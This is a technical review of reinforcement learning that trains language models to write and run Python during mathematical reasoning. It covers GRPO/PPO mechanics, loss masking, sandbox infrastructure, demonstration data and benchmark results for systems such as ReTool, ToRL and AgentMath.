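# Reinforcement learning with code tools for mathematics and programming, and whether the gains carry over to open-domain search

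## Background: language models, tools and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with code tools trains a language model to write short programs while reasoning, run them, read the output and continue. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule checks the final answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. ReTool and ToRL, both from spring 2025, are the best-known early examples and concern competition mathematics. Researchers have since applied much the same method to programming and web search.

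Both parts of the method already existed. In 2022, language models were already writing programs for an interpreter to run, and the main training algorithm dates from 2017.

### Why language models miscalculate

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces digits the same way, so when it writes that 347 × 28 = 9716, it relies on learned patterns rather than a calculator.

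Language models can add short numbers unaided, but they fail more often as the numbers get longer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to add two numbers of equal length, with 100 random pairs at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Without a tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models were already making mistakes at 20 digits. Most errors were of two kinds. In some, the answer fitted a sum in which one number was shifted a few places sideways. In others, the model carried a one when the column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. Together, these accounted for 92.4% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5.

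Slipping seems to be related to tokens. GPT-5's software splits long numbers into three-digit tokens, and the model did noticeably better when the length was a multiple of three. Carrying is difficult for a different reason. Carries move from right to left, but the model writes from left to right, so the first digit it writes may depend on the rightmost column. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and the prompt told them to write only the answer, so it would be a mistake to apply the exact percentages to newer systems.

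Multiplication is worse, because each digit of the result depends on many digits of both inputs. By taking apart a small model that had learned to multiply, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traced the trouble to standard training, which does not push a model to connect digits that stand far apart. The errors are not random noise either. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, ran small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got a digit wrong near the right-hand end, the wrong digit was usually still odd where it should be odd and even where it should be even. (Qwen is the family of open models from Alibaba on which both ReTool and ToRL build.)

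Longer solutions are more likely to contain an error. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, illustrated this with a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time. Its chance of getting 50 additions in a row right is 0.9 to the power 50, or about half a percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is probably too simple. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, including list reversal and arithmetic, and found that a formula with independent errors per token fits badly. They propose that small inaccuracies build up over the length of the text and cause a wrong token only when they cross a threshold, so accuracy stays near perfect for a while and then falls. Bie and colleagues, however, found that carrying errors do behave much like independent accidents.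 Both groups found that accuracy declines, though the shape of the decline is unsettled.

A code interpreter runs the code a model writes and returns whatever it prints, so the model doesn't have to do the calculation itself. The interpreter can add 100-digit numbers exactly. In the addition test, the one exception to the general decline was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution switched on, which usually wrote a short Python script. Its remaining errors occurred because it sometimes did not use the tool and sometimes copied the result incorrectly. Chen and colleagues pointed to further advantages. A program can solve a cubic equation by calling an algebra library, while a model cannot do so reliably in prose. A program can also repeat a step fifty times with a two-line loop, which a model would need a great deal of text to write out.

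### Running code before reinforcement learning

Two groups arrived at nearly the same technique in November 2022. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, and Chen and colleagues both asked the model to write a Python program that computes the answer. Neither group trained a model. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model, which was OpenAI's Codex in most experiments, wrote programs in the same style. In the rival method, chain-of-thought prompting, the examples show reasoning in ordinary sentences and the model does the arithmetic itself.

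On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gao and colleagues measured 72.0% accuracy when the model reasoned in programs and 65.6% when it reasoned in sentences. They then replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with sentences but only to 61.2% with programs. To find out whether the large numbers had caused errors in arithmetic or in reasoning, they compared what the model wrote for the two versions of the same question. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the reasoning was nearly identical, which points to arithmetic as the cause. In the other nine, large numbers may also have disrupted the reasoning.

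Chen and colleagues found an average gain of about 12 percentage points across eight datasets, with the largest gains on financial questions where the figures run into the millions. They also tried a simpler fix, in which the model reasons in sentences and a calculator then corrects its equations. This raised the GSM8K score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for full programs. The calculator relied on rigid pattern-matching and missed many of the equations.

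In PAL, the program ran once, at the end, and the model never received the output, so it could not revise its solution after an error message or an absurd result. Tool-integrated reasoning made this possible by alternating written steps with code and the results of running it. Open models in 2023 were much worse at this than GPT-4, so researchers trained them by supervised fine-tuning, in which a weaker model learns to reproduce good solutions from a stronger one token by token.

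Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, had GPT-4 solve the training problems of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder set drawn from competitions, in the alternating format. They discarded attempts with wrong answers or tool errors, which left 16,000 examples. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on these alone scored 40.2% on the MATH test problems, compared with 22.7% for the best earlier open model, which was ten times its size. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *MathCoder*, used a similar method with 80,000 problems. Their examples contained both the code and its printed output, but they set the training loss to zero on the output, as later work also did, because in use the interpreter produces it rather than the model.

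The weakness of imitation was apparent from the start. Gou and colleagues observed that their data mostly showed one valid solution per problem, although many exist, and that a model trained on it explores too narrowly. They had the model generate 64 attempts per problem, kept the correct ones, had a larger model complete some of the failed ones correctly, and retrained the model on the mixture. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.2% to 44.6%. The method partly resembles reinforcement learning, since the model learns from its own correct solutions.

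In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Alibaba trained models to use Python, first by imitation on nearly 400,000 problems and then with a round of reinforcement learning. Using Python raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score only slightly on MATH, from 83.6% to 85.2%, but from 41.6% to 55.6% on OlympiadBench, which is much harder.

Three 2025 papers criticize using imitation to teach models to use tools. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that imitation ties a model to its curated training data, and that such a model often fails on unfamiliar patterns or cannot adapt when and how it calls the tool. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) objects to "predetermined tool usage patterns" and adds that the Qwen team published too little of its implementation for others to understand how it combined the tool with reinforcement learning. *ToolRL* (Qian,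 Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) says that supervised models struggle with unfamiliar or complex tool use. All three papers use this criticism to justify a new method, and experiments are needed to show how much reinforcement learning adds to good imitation.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the digits of 2 to the power 100. The model writes a sentence of reasoning and a two-line program. The surrounding software pauses the model, runs the program and pastes the result, 115, into the text. The model then resumes writing and gives 115 as its answer.

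In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the *policy*, a rule that gives probabilities for the next token. The complete attempt, from the first sentence to the final answer, is a *trajectory* or rollout. A *turn* is a stretch of the model's own text that ends in a tool call or a final answer, so this trajectory has two turns. The pasted "115" is an *observation*, text that a tool returned. The interpreter runs inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where a faulty program cannot damage the training system. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so clumsy and elegant solutions that end in 115 get the same reward.

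*Agentic reinforcement learning* means reinforcement learning in which the model acts over several turns and receives observations between them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set out the difference from earlier practice in formal terms. In the older setting there is a single step: the prompt is the whole situation, the model responds, a score arrives and the episode is over. In the agentic setting there is a state of the world $s_t$ that changes with each action $a_t$, and the model has access only to an observation of it. Training then maximises the expected sum of rewards along the trajectory $\tau$,

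$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With an outcome reward all the terms are zero except the last. The difficulty is to work out which of several thousand tokens deserve the credit for that one number.

### PPO and GRPO

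The standard answer uses the *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than expected. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely. Generating trajectories is expensive, so one would like to make several updates from each batch. But the advantages describe the policy that generated the batch, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that repeated updates on the same data often change the policy destructively. Their algorithm, PPO, limits the incentive to change. It maximises

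$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

For a language model, $a_t$ is a token, $s_t$ is the text before it, $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the trajectory was generated. A typical value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2. With that value, if a token had probability 0.30 and its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.36 and is flat after that. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.24 and is flat below that. Because the formula takes a minimum, a change in the wrong direction is still penalized in full.

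Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. Without clipping, it was −0.39, worse than random, because training failed badly on one task. ReTool trains its model with PPO, and the model generates each token from the preceding text, including any output from the interpreter.

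PPO still needs an advantage for every token, and it obtains one by training a second network, the value model, to predict the expected score from any point in the text. That network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a great deal of memory. It is also hard to train, because the only reward comes at the last token. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with it. The policy makes $G$ attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the others:

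$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in attempt $i$ receives the same $\hat{A}_i$, which goes into the clipped objective as before. The original version also subtracts a penalty, the KL term, when the policy moves away from a fixed reference model. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations drop this term, and the tool-use method in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops it too.

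In ToRL, for example, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and receives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose 4 attempts are correct. The mean reward is (4 − 12)/16 = −0.5. The correct attempts lie 1.5 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.5 below it, so the variance is (4 × 2.25 + 12 × 0.25)/16 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.866. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of 1.5/0.866 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.5/0.866 = −0.58.

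This calculation follows the definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), in which the variance is an average over all 16 attempts. Software that divides by 15 instead gets +1.68 and −0.56, but the difference is unimportant. Rewards of 1 and 0, instead of +1 and −1, have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, and give the same advantages of +1.73 and −0.58.

The same arithmetic for other groups of 16 looks like this:

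| Correct attempts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | −0.88 | 0.48 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.87 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.88 | 0.48 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | +1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for every attempt. The standard deviation is also zero. To avoid dividing zero by zero, implementations add a small constant to it, written $\varepsilon$ in the account of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Every advantage is then zero, so the rewards give no direction in which to change the model, even though the computer has generated 16 long solutions and run their programs. The difficulty of the training problems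 therefore matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each candidate problem beforehand and kept only problems with between two and five correct answers.

A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, more than twice what each success gets when there are four. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. GRPO reinforces a rare success just as strongly if it was a lucky guess.

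GRPO also gives the same advantage to every token the model generates in a trajectory. When a model writes a broken program, reads the error message, repairs the program and gets the right answer, the broken program receives the same +1.73 as the repair. A correct program in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer receives −0.58. These errors tend to average out only over many attempts, and in longer trajectories more tokens share the same advantage.

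### The benchmarks and the two questions

Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in this field. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 competition problems a year, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. GAIA tests general assistants on practical questions whose short answers may take several steps of browsing, reading files and calculating to find. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check.

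This report asks two questions. The first is how much of a higher AIME score comes from reinforcement learning, and how much from the interpreter, the starting model or the way of measuring. The second is whether the gain carries over to open-domain search, as measured by BrowseComp. Two claims about this are easy to confuse. *Skill transfer* means that a model trained only with an interpreter also gets better at finding things on the web. *Recipe transfer* means that the same training method succeeds when researchers repeat it with search data, as with Search-R1, an early system that learned to query a search engine.

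The training recipe can transfer to search even if the skill learned with code tools does not, and there is reason to expect the skill to transfer less easily. An interpreter returns only what follows from the program the model wrote, while a search engine returns other people's text, which may be irrelevant, out of date or false. Using an interpreter to calculate 2 to the power 100 gives a model no practice at recognizing these problems.

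## Building the training loop: writing, running and reading code

ReTool and ToRL use almost the same procedure to pause the model, run its program and paste the output into the text.

### One trajectory from prompt to answer

Feng and colleagues illustrate ReTool with a competition problem. The task is to find the greatest four-digit number N such that changing any one of its digits to 1 gives a multiple of 7. The answer is the sum of the quotient and the remainder when N is divided by 1000.

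The prompt instructs the model to solve the problem step by step and lets it write Python where that helps. Each program must be a complete script with its own imports, placed between opening and closing code tags. The final answer goes inside a "boxed" command so the scoring software can find it.

The model restates the problem and writes a short program that computes the remainders of 1000, 100, 10 and 1 on division by 7. When the model produces the closing code tag, the software pauses generation and sends the program to the sandbox, which returns the remainders 6, 2, 3 and 1. The software appends them to the text between interpreter tags, and the model resumes writing. Without the pause, the model would keep writing and guess the output instead of using the interpreter's result.

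The model uses these remainders to set up equations for the four digits. It then writes a second program, which tries possible first digits from 9 down and prints N = 5694, quotient 5, remainder 694 and sum 699. The model reads the output, writes 699 in the box and stops. Feng and colleagues print a shortened form of the trajectory, which has three turns and two observations.

The answer is easy to check by hand:

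| Digit changed to 1 | New number | As a multiple of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thousands | 1694 | 7 × 242 |
| Hundreds | 5194 | 7 × 742 |
| Tens | 5614 | 7 × 802 |
| Units | 5691 | 7 × 813 |

Feng and colleagues also print an attempt at the same problem from before reinforcement learning, when the model worked in text alone. It found N = 5624 and gave the wrong answer, 629. They attribute the mistake to numerical errors in a laborious calculation. But 5624 does have the required property, since changing each digit to 1 in turn gives 1624, 5124, 5614 and 5621, all multiples of 7. It isn't the greatest such number, though. The equations fix the other three digits as 5, 6 and 4, but they determine the tens digit only up to a multiple of 7, so it can be 2 or 9, and the text-only attempt missed the 9. In this example, the program seems to have helped by trying every case at least as much as by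 doing the arithmetic correctly.

### How the software recognizes a tool call

ToRL uses a shorter prompt, which asks the model to combine reasoning in natural language with programs and to box its final answer. The model writes its program in an ordinary Markdown code block and then opens a second block labelled "output". When that label appears, the software pauses the model, runs the most recent code block and fills in the output block before letting the model continue.

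*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later system from Microsoft, replaces such markers with a structured request. The model writes each call in JSON, a standard format for labelled data, with the tool's name in one field and the program in another. Shang, Liu and colleagues argue that this removes any ambiguity about where the code begins and ends, and that it extends easily to other tools. If the JSON is malformed, the model gets an error message. Otherwise it gets one of four responses: the printed output; if nothing was printed, the result as an interactive Python session would show it; an error message; or a notice that the program ran out of time. Without a time limit, a program with an infinite loop would never return.

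The training loop is much the same whichever tool the model calls. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training system that uses one interface for code execution, web search and other tools. An attempt ends when the model responds without calling a tool, uses up its allowance of calls, reaches a length limit or causes a runtime error. The similarity of the loop across tools is one reason to expect the recipe to transfer to search, since the software can paste search results into the trajectory as text, just as it does with code output.

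### Leaving the tool's output out of training

A finished trajectory contains text from both the model and the interpreter. If PPO or GRPO also reinforced the interpreter's tokens, a success on the digit problem would train the model to write "N = 5694" itself, without running any code. If the interpreter's output was correct but the attempt failed for another reason, training would make the model less likely to predict that output. The model did not choose these tokens, so the loss should exclude them.

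The solution is loss masking. Each token $t$ gets a weight $m_t$, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if a tool returned it. One common way to write the clipped objective is then

$$J(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t\,\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right].$$

The observation stays in the text, and the model's later tokens still depend on it. Its own tokens are left out of the sum, so no update directly raises or lowers the probability of the interpreter's output.

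ReTool and ToRL both mask the output of executed code when computing the loss. In ToRL, masking is meant to keep the model from memorizing particular outputs instead of learning general ways of reasoning, and the paper reports that it made training much more stable. ReTool also cites stability. Neither paper gives figures for a run without masking.

*AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a project of Tsinghua University and Tencent, measured the effect of masking in supervised training. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 example solutions, masking based on the results of running the code raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.5% on AIME 2024 and from 50.8% to 53.3% on AIME 2025. However, supervised training treats every example as correct, so it never pushes the model away from a valid output. The benefit could be quite different in size in reinforcement learning, where the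 case for masking rests mainly on the argument about credit.

### What to return when a program fails

Both systems return error messages to the model as well as successful results. Li and colleagues did this because they hypothesized that the messages would help the model write better code afterwards. In one of their examples, the model has to evaluate a polynomial by Horner's method, which nests the multiplications. Its first program indexes a single number as if it were a list, and the interpreter returns a TypeError. The model explains the mistake, rewrites the function and gets the right result.

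Feng and colleagues show a similar repair in a problem about coins. The program calls a function named "greedy" that it never defines, so the interpreter returns a NameError. The model then writes that the functions need to be in the same scope and generates a new version that includes the missing definition.

The two systems differ in how much of the error message they keep. Python reports an error as a traceback, which lists the places in the code that led to the failure and gives the error itself on the last line. In ReTool's coin example, the model receives the whole traceback, including the long random names of temporary files. Li and colleagues keep only the last line, such as "NameError: name 'a' is not defined", because the file paths take up space and are irrelevant to the problem. Trimming also removes the line number where the program failed, which matters little in a ten-line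 script but would probably matter more in a long program. Shang and colleagues return the traceback.

### Isolating the code

The model writing the programs is still learning, and its programs can fail badly. Li and colleagues first tried the Python executor from Qwen-Agent, Alibaba's software for building agents. It responded extremely quickly but did not isolate the programs from the training system, so a program that accessed memory illegally could have crashed the whole training run. They switched to Sandbox Fusion, which is slightly slower but isolated. Shang and colleagues also mention programs that start uncontrolled threads or call external libraries that are hard to stop.

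Isolation also makes it possible to spread the work over many machines. ReTool uses a pool of sandbox workers, and each takes a new program from the queue when it has capacity, so a slow program delays only one worker.

Another choice is whether the sandbox keeps any state between calls. ReTool's prompt requires complete scripts, which suits a sandbox that starts afresh each time. If the first program computes a list, the model has to recompute it in the second or copy it from the printed output. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that keeps variables, imports and intermediate results throughout an attempt, so the model can inspect and extend earlier work.

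*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) compares sandboxes that start afresh with persistent ones, using an agent that analyses data about deceptive reviews, over ten runs with 150 iterations in total. The agent hit 1,213 errors with fresh sandboxes and 91 with persistent ones. The text per iteration was also 3.9 times as long with fresh sandboxes, because the agent had to repeat imports, reload the data and re-explain earlier calculations.

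These figures probably overstate the difference for a system like ReTool. Undefined variables were a main cause of the errors, which suggests that the agent often wrote code as if its earlier variables still existed. That study did not involve reinforcement learning, whereas a model that trains with fresh sandboxes can learn to write complete scripts. Competition problems also need less repeated setup than data analysis, since there is usually no dataset to load.

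In a persistent sandbox such as a notebook, people may run cells out of order and lose track of what each variable contains. *I-PTC* (2026) argues that this is less of a problem for an agent, because its trajectory records every program, output and error in the order of execution. The paper's system also runs each program one statement at a time, so the results of earlier statements survive if a later one fails. The practical disadvantage of persistent sandboxes is that the software must keep a separate session for every attempt and send each call to the right one, whereas a complete script can run on any free worker.

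### The price of each tool call

Running the model's programs slows training considerably, because the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model sit idle while the software waits for the interpreter. Li and colleagues therefore cap the number of interpreter calls per attempt. Once the model reaches the cap, the software ignores any further programs and the model has to finish in text.

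They measured the average time per training step on eight A800 GPUs:

| Calls allowed per attempt | Seconds per step | Increase over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 118 | |
| 1 | 237 | 101% |
| 2 | 288 | 22% |

In ToRL's standard setup, each training step includes 16 attempts at each of 128 problems, or 2,048 attempts. Allowing one code call per attempt roughly doubles the time per step. Allowing a second adds much less, perhaps because many attempts do not use it, although Li and colleagues do not break the time down. Raising the cap from one call to two increased the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by about 2 percentage points, but Li and colleagues used a cap of one by default to save time.

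A cap of one call limits the usefulness of returning error messages. If the call fails, the model can read the message and write a corrected program, but the software will not run it. The repair in the Horner example needs two calls. Some of the benefit of a second call may therefore come from correcting mistakes, though the experiment does not separate this from the benefit of doing two different calculations.

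Later systems allow far more calls. Luo and colleagues report that their model made about 27 calls per attempt on complex problems, in trajectories that averaged 24,000 tokens. They started training with a cap of 48 calls and raised it to 72 and then 96, each time after more than 10% of attempts had hit the limit. With that many calls, waiting for each program in turn would be impractical.

### Keeping the GPUs busy

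Part of the solution is to avoid repeating work after each pause. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache, which it uses to produce the next token. If the software discarded the cache during a pause, the model would have to process the entire trajectory again. ReTool keeps the cache and computes new entries only for the interpreter's output. When a 5,000-token attempt receives a 20-token result, the model processes only those 20 tokens. Feng and colleagues adopted this mainly to reduce the memory used by rollouts.

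The larger problem is that attempts take different amounts of time. In the simplest arrangement, the software gives each GPU an equal share of the attempts and advances them all one turn at a time. Every attempt then waits for the slowest one, and with many turns this happens again and again. Luo and colleagues measured what happened as they replaced parts of this arrangement:

| Training system (each row adds to the one above) | Seconds per step |
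| --- | --- |
| Fixed batches, all attempts in step | 3,600–4,000 |
| Each attempt proceeds independently | 2,100–2,500 |
| Long attempts split across training steps | 1,100–1,300 |
| New work goes to the least loaded GPUs | 750–900 |

The first change lets the GPUs work on other attempts while one waits for its program to finish. Luo and colleagues also moved the programs to a cluster of parallel sandboxes, which cut the delay per call from 175 seconds to 1.2.

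The second change handles very long attempts. The software stops an attempt after a set number of tokens or calls, saves it and continues it in the next training step. Splitting attempts into up to four segments reduced the time for 100 steps from 62 hours to 22. More segments brought no further gain, because scheduling them also takes time.

Because training updates the model between steps, an earlier version of the policy may have written the first part of a split attempt. Too much text from earlier versions could make the advantages less reliable for training the current policy. Luo and colleagues found no clear sign of harm. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 70.5% without splitting, 70.8% with four segments and 69.5% with eight.

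The last change takes account of the cache. The software counts a half-finished attempt as a heavier load than a new one, because its long text takes up memory. Where possible, the software also returns each attempt to the machine that already holds its cache.

Shang and colleagues had a related problem with memory. Their software could not predict how long each attempt would become, so it started all of them at once. When a GPU's cache overflowed, the software evicted half the unfinished attempts and recomputed them later. Their new scheduler gives each GPU only as many attempts as its memory can safely hold and adds more as space becomes free. It sends out each program as soon as the model has written it, without waiting for the other attempts.

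Shang and colleagues also built a separate service that runs the programs on the CPUs of a cluster with 64 MI300X GPUs. The service puts calls in a central queue, groups them in batches of up to 64 and distributes the batches to machines with 1,024 workers each. It handled up to 45,000 calls in a single training step and returned results in 0.3 seconds on average. Each step involved 32 attempts at each of 512 problems, so the average was at most about three calls per attempt, far fewer than in AgentMath. The service also checks the final answers, because the checking software was occasionally slow enough to hold up training too. With this system, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 510 steps within a week.

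Some newer systems generate trajectories separately from training. *ProRL Agent* (2026) does this with an independent service, for agents that search the web as well as agents that write code. In tests on software engineering tasks, balancing the load, speeding up the command-line tool and clearing out abandoned jobs each let the service complete more attempts per second.

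## Choosing the starting model and the training problems

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows now and then. If the model never writes a program, it cannot be rewarded for using the interpreter. If it never solves a problem, every attempt at that problem gets the same score. Researchers therefore need a model that sometimes uses the tool and problems that it sometimes solves.

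### Starting without demonstrations

The simplest option is to start with a base model, trained only to predict text, and show it no examples of tool use. Li and colleagues did this for ToRL with the Qwen2.5-Math base models, using the prompt to elicit code. The share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 training steps. The final 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version when given the interpreter.

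The ToRL models wrote many programs from the beginning, perhaps because Qwen2.5-Math specializes in mathematics. Mai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent RL Scaling Law*, object that starting with a model that can already use tools makes it hard to see how that skill develops. Their method, ZeroTIR, starts from the general Qwen2.5 base model and also uses no demonstrations. After training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote code in 89% of its answers. The instruction-tuned version of the same general model wrote no code when given the tool.

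ZeroTIR solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and 8 of the 30 from 2025, while ToRL solved 13 and 9. The difference is too small to favour either, and Luo and colleagues list slightly different results for ZeroTIR, 14 and 9. Starting from a model specialised in mathematics therefore seems unnecessary, although both systems start from Qwen models, whose peculiarities make this conclusion less certain.

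Starting without demonstrations works badly for "thinking" models, which have already been trained to reason at length in text before answering. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The model rarely called the interpreter at first, and the number of calls then fell to about zero. A thinking model can often earn the full reward by reasoning in text alone, so an outcome reward gives it little incentive to use the tool.

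Merely offering the tool can also lower a model's accuracy, even when the model rarely uses it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, a full training recipe from May 2026, tests Qwen3 thinking models on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition-style problems. With the tool available, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.07 calls per attempt across 400 attempts, and the 30-billion-parameter model made practically none. Yet accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger one.

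### Turning text solutions into demonstrations

A cold start teaches the model to use the tool by imitation before reinforcement learning begins. Solutions with tool calls are scarce, but long solutions in plain text are plentiful, so for ReTool, Feng and colleagues converted text solutions into ones with tool calls. They collected the text solutions from public sources such as Open-Thoughts and used human experts and DeepSeek-R1 to remove invalid ones.

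Feng and colleagues then instructed a language model to rewrite each solution, replacing manual calculations with complete Python scripts and their output and leaving everything else unchanged, including failed attempts. For instance, a passage that works out the remainder of 1000 divided by 7 would become a one-line program followed by the output 6. The researchers then checked the format so that the training software could recognize every tool call, and discarded solutions with wrong final answers.

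Neither check, as described, involves running the code. The rewriting model is prompted to write the interpreter's output as well as the program. Because the rest of the solution stays the same, the final answer could be correct even if the program is faulty or the output is invented.

With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the cold start raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 10.0% to 14.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 46.0%. The cold start did more for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which went from 26.7% to 40.9% and then to 67.0%. Feng and colleagues report no run that skips the cold start and goes straight to reinforcement learning with the interpreter, so these results do not show that it was necessary. Other models of the smaller size reached similar scores without one:

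| System | Starting model | Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | none | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| ZeroTIR | Qwen2.5-7B base | none | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ReTool | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | rewritten text solutions | 46.0% | 32.6% |

Readers cannot rank the methods from the table, because the starting models and training problems differ. Feng and colleagues also averaged their results over 32 attempts at each question, whereas Li and colleagues counted one attempt.

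### Real and stitched demonstrations

Yu and colleagues call ReTool's demonstrations "stitched", because someone else's text surrounds the code. They argue that such data shows how to call a tool but not when or why, or what to do after a call fails. As an alternative, they had Qwen3-Coder-30B solve problems from beginning to end with a working interpreter. They then fine-tuned two models on each kind of data and tested them on AIME 2024, before any reinforcement learning:

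| Model | Demonstrations | Average over 32 attempts | At least one of 32 correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | stitched | 6.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | real | 17.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | stitched | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | real | 33.2% | 75.7% |

The gap is large, but the two datasets differ in more than the stitching. The real set has 3,000 trajectories, a third of them for LeetCode programming problems, and a scoring model chose the best trajectories for two thirds of the set. The stitched set comes from ReTool and has about 2,000 examples. Yu and colleagues do not report results for reinforcement learning that starts from the stitched version. ReTool's 7-billion-parameter model recovered from a low score after its cold start, so reinforcement learning might shrink the gap.

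Before any of this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 using text alone. Even training on the real demonstrations left it well below that score. It surpassed the score only after reinforcement learning, reaching 72.6%.

Luo and colleagues give reason to think that much of the trouble with stitched data is repairable. For AgentMath, they also had a language model insert programs into text solutions and make up the outputs. They then cleaned the 20,000 examples step by step and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each version:

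| Training data (each row adds to the one above) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stitched solutions as first generated | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Consistent format | 47.4% | 40.1% |
| Programs that run | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| Real outputs in place of invented ones | 56.3% | 48.3% |
| Examples of repairing failed programs | 58.6% | 50.8% |

Training on plain text solutions, with no tool, gave 57.1% and 49.2%. The uncleaned demonstrations did much worse than this, and the cleaned ones did slightly better. Fixing the format helped most and takes the least work.

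A cold start can use very few examples. In *CoRT*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that a thinking model often worked out a calculation in text before running any code, or rechecked the interpreter's arithmetic by hand. They took 30 old AIME problems and inserted hints into the model's reasoning at those points, such as a remark that the work looks tedious and Python could simplify it. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on these 30 solutions left its AIME 2024 accuracy about the same, 72.1% against 72.9%, but shortened its answers by roughly 30%. They then sampled solutions from this model, kept correct ones without the two habits, and retrained on 830 examples, which raised accuracy to 76.7%.

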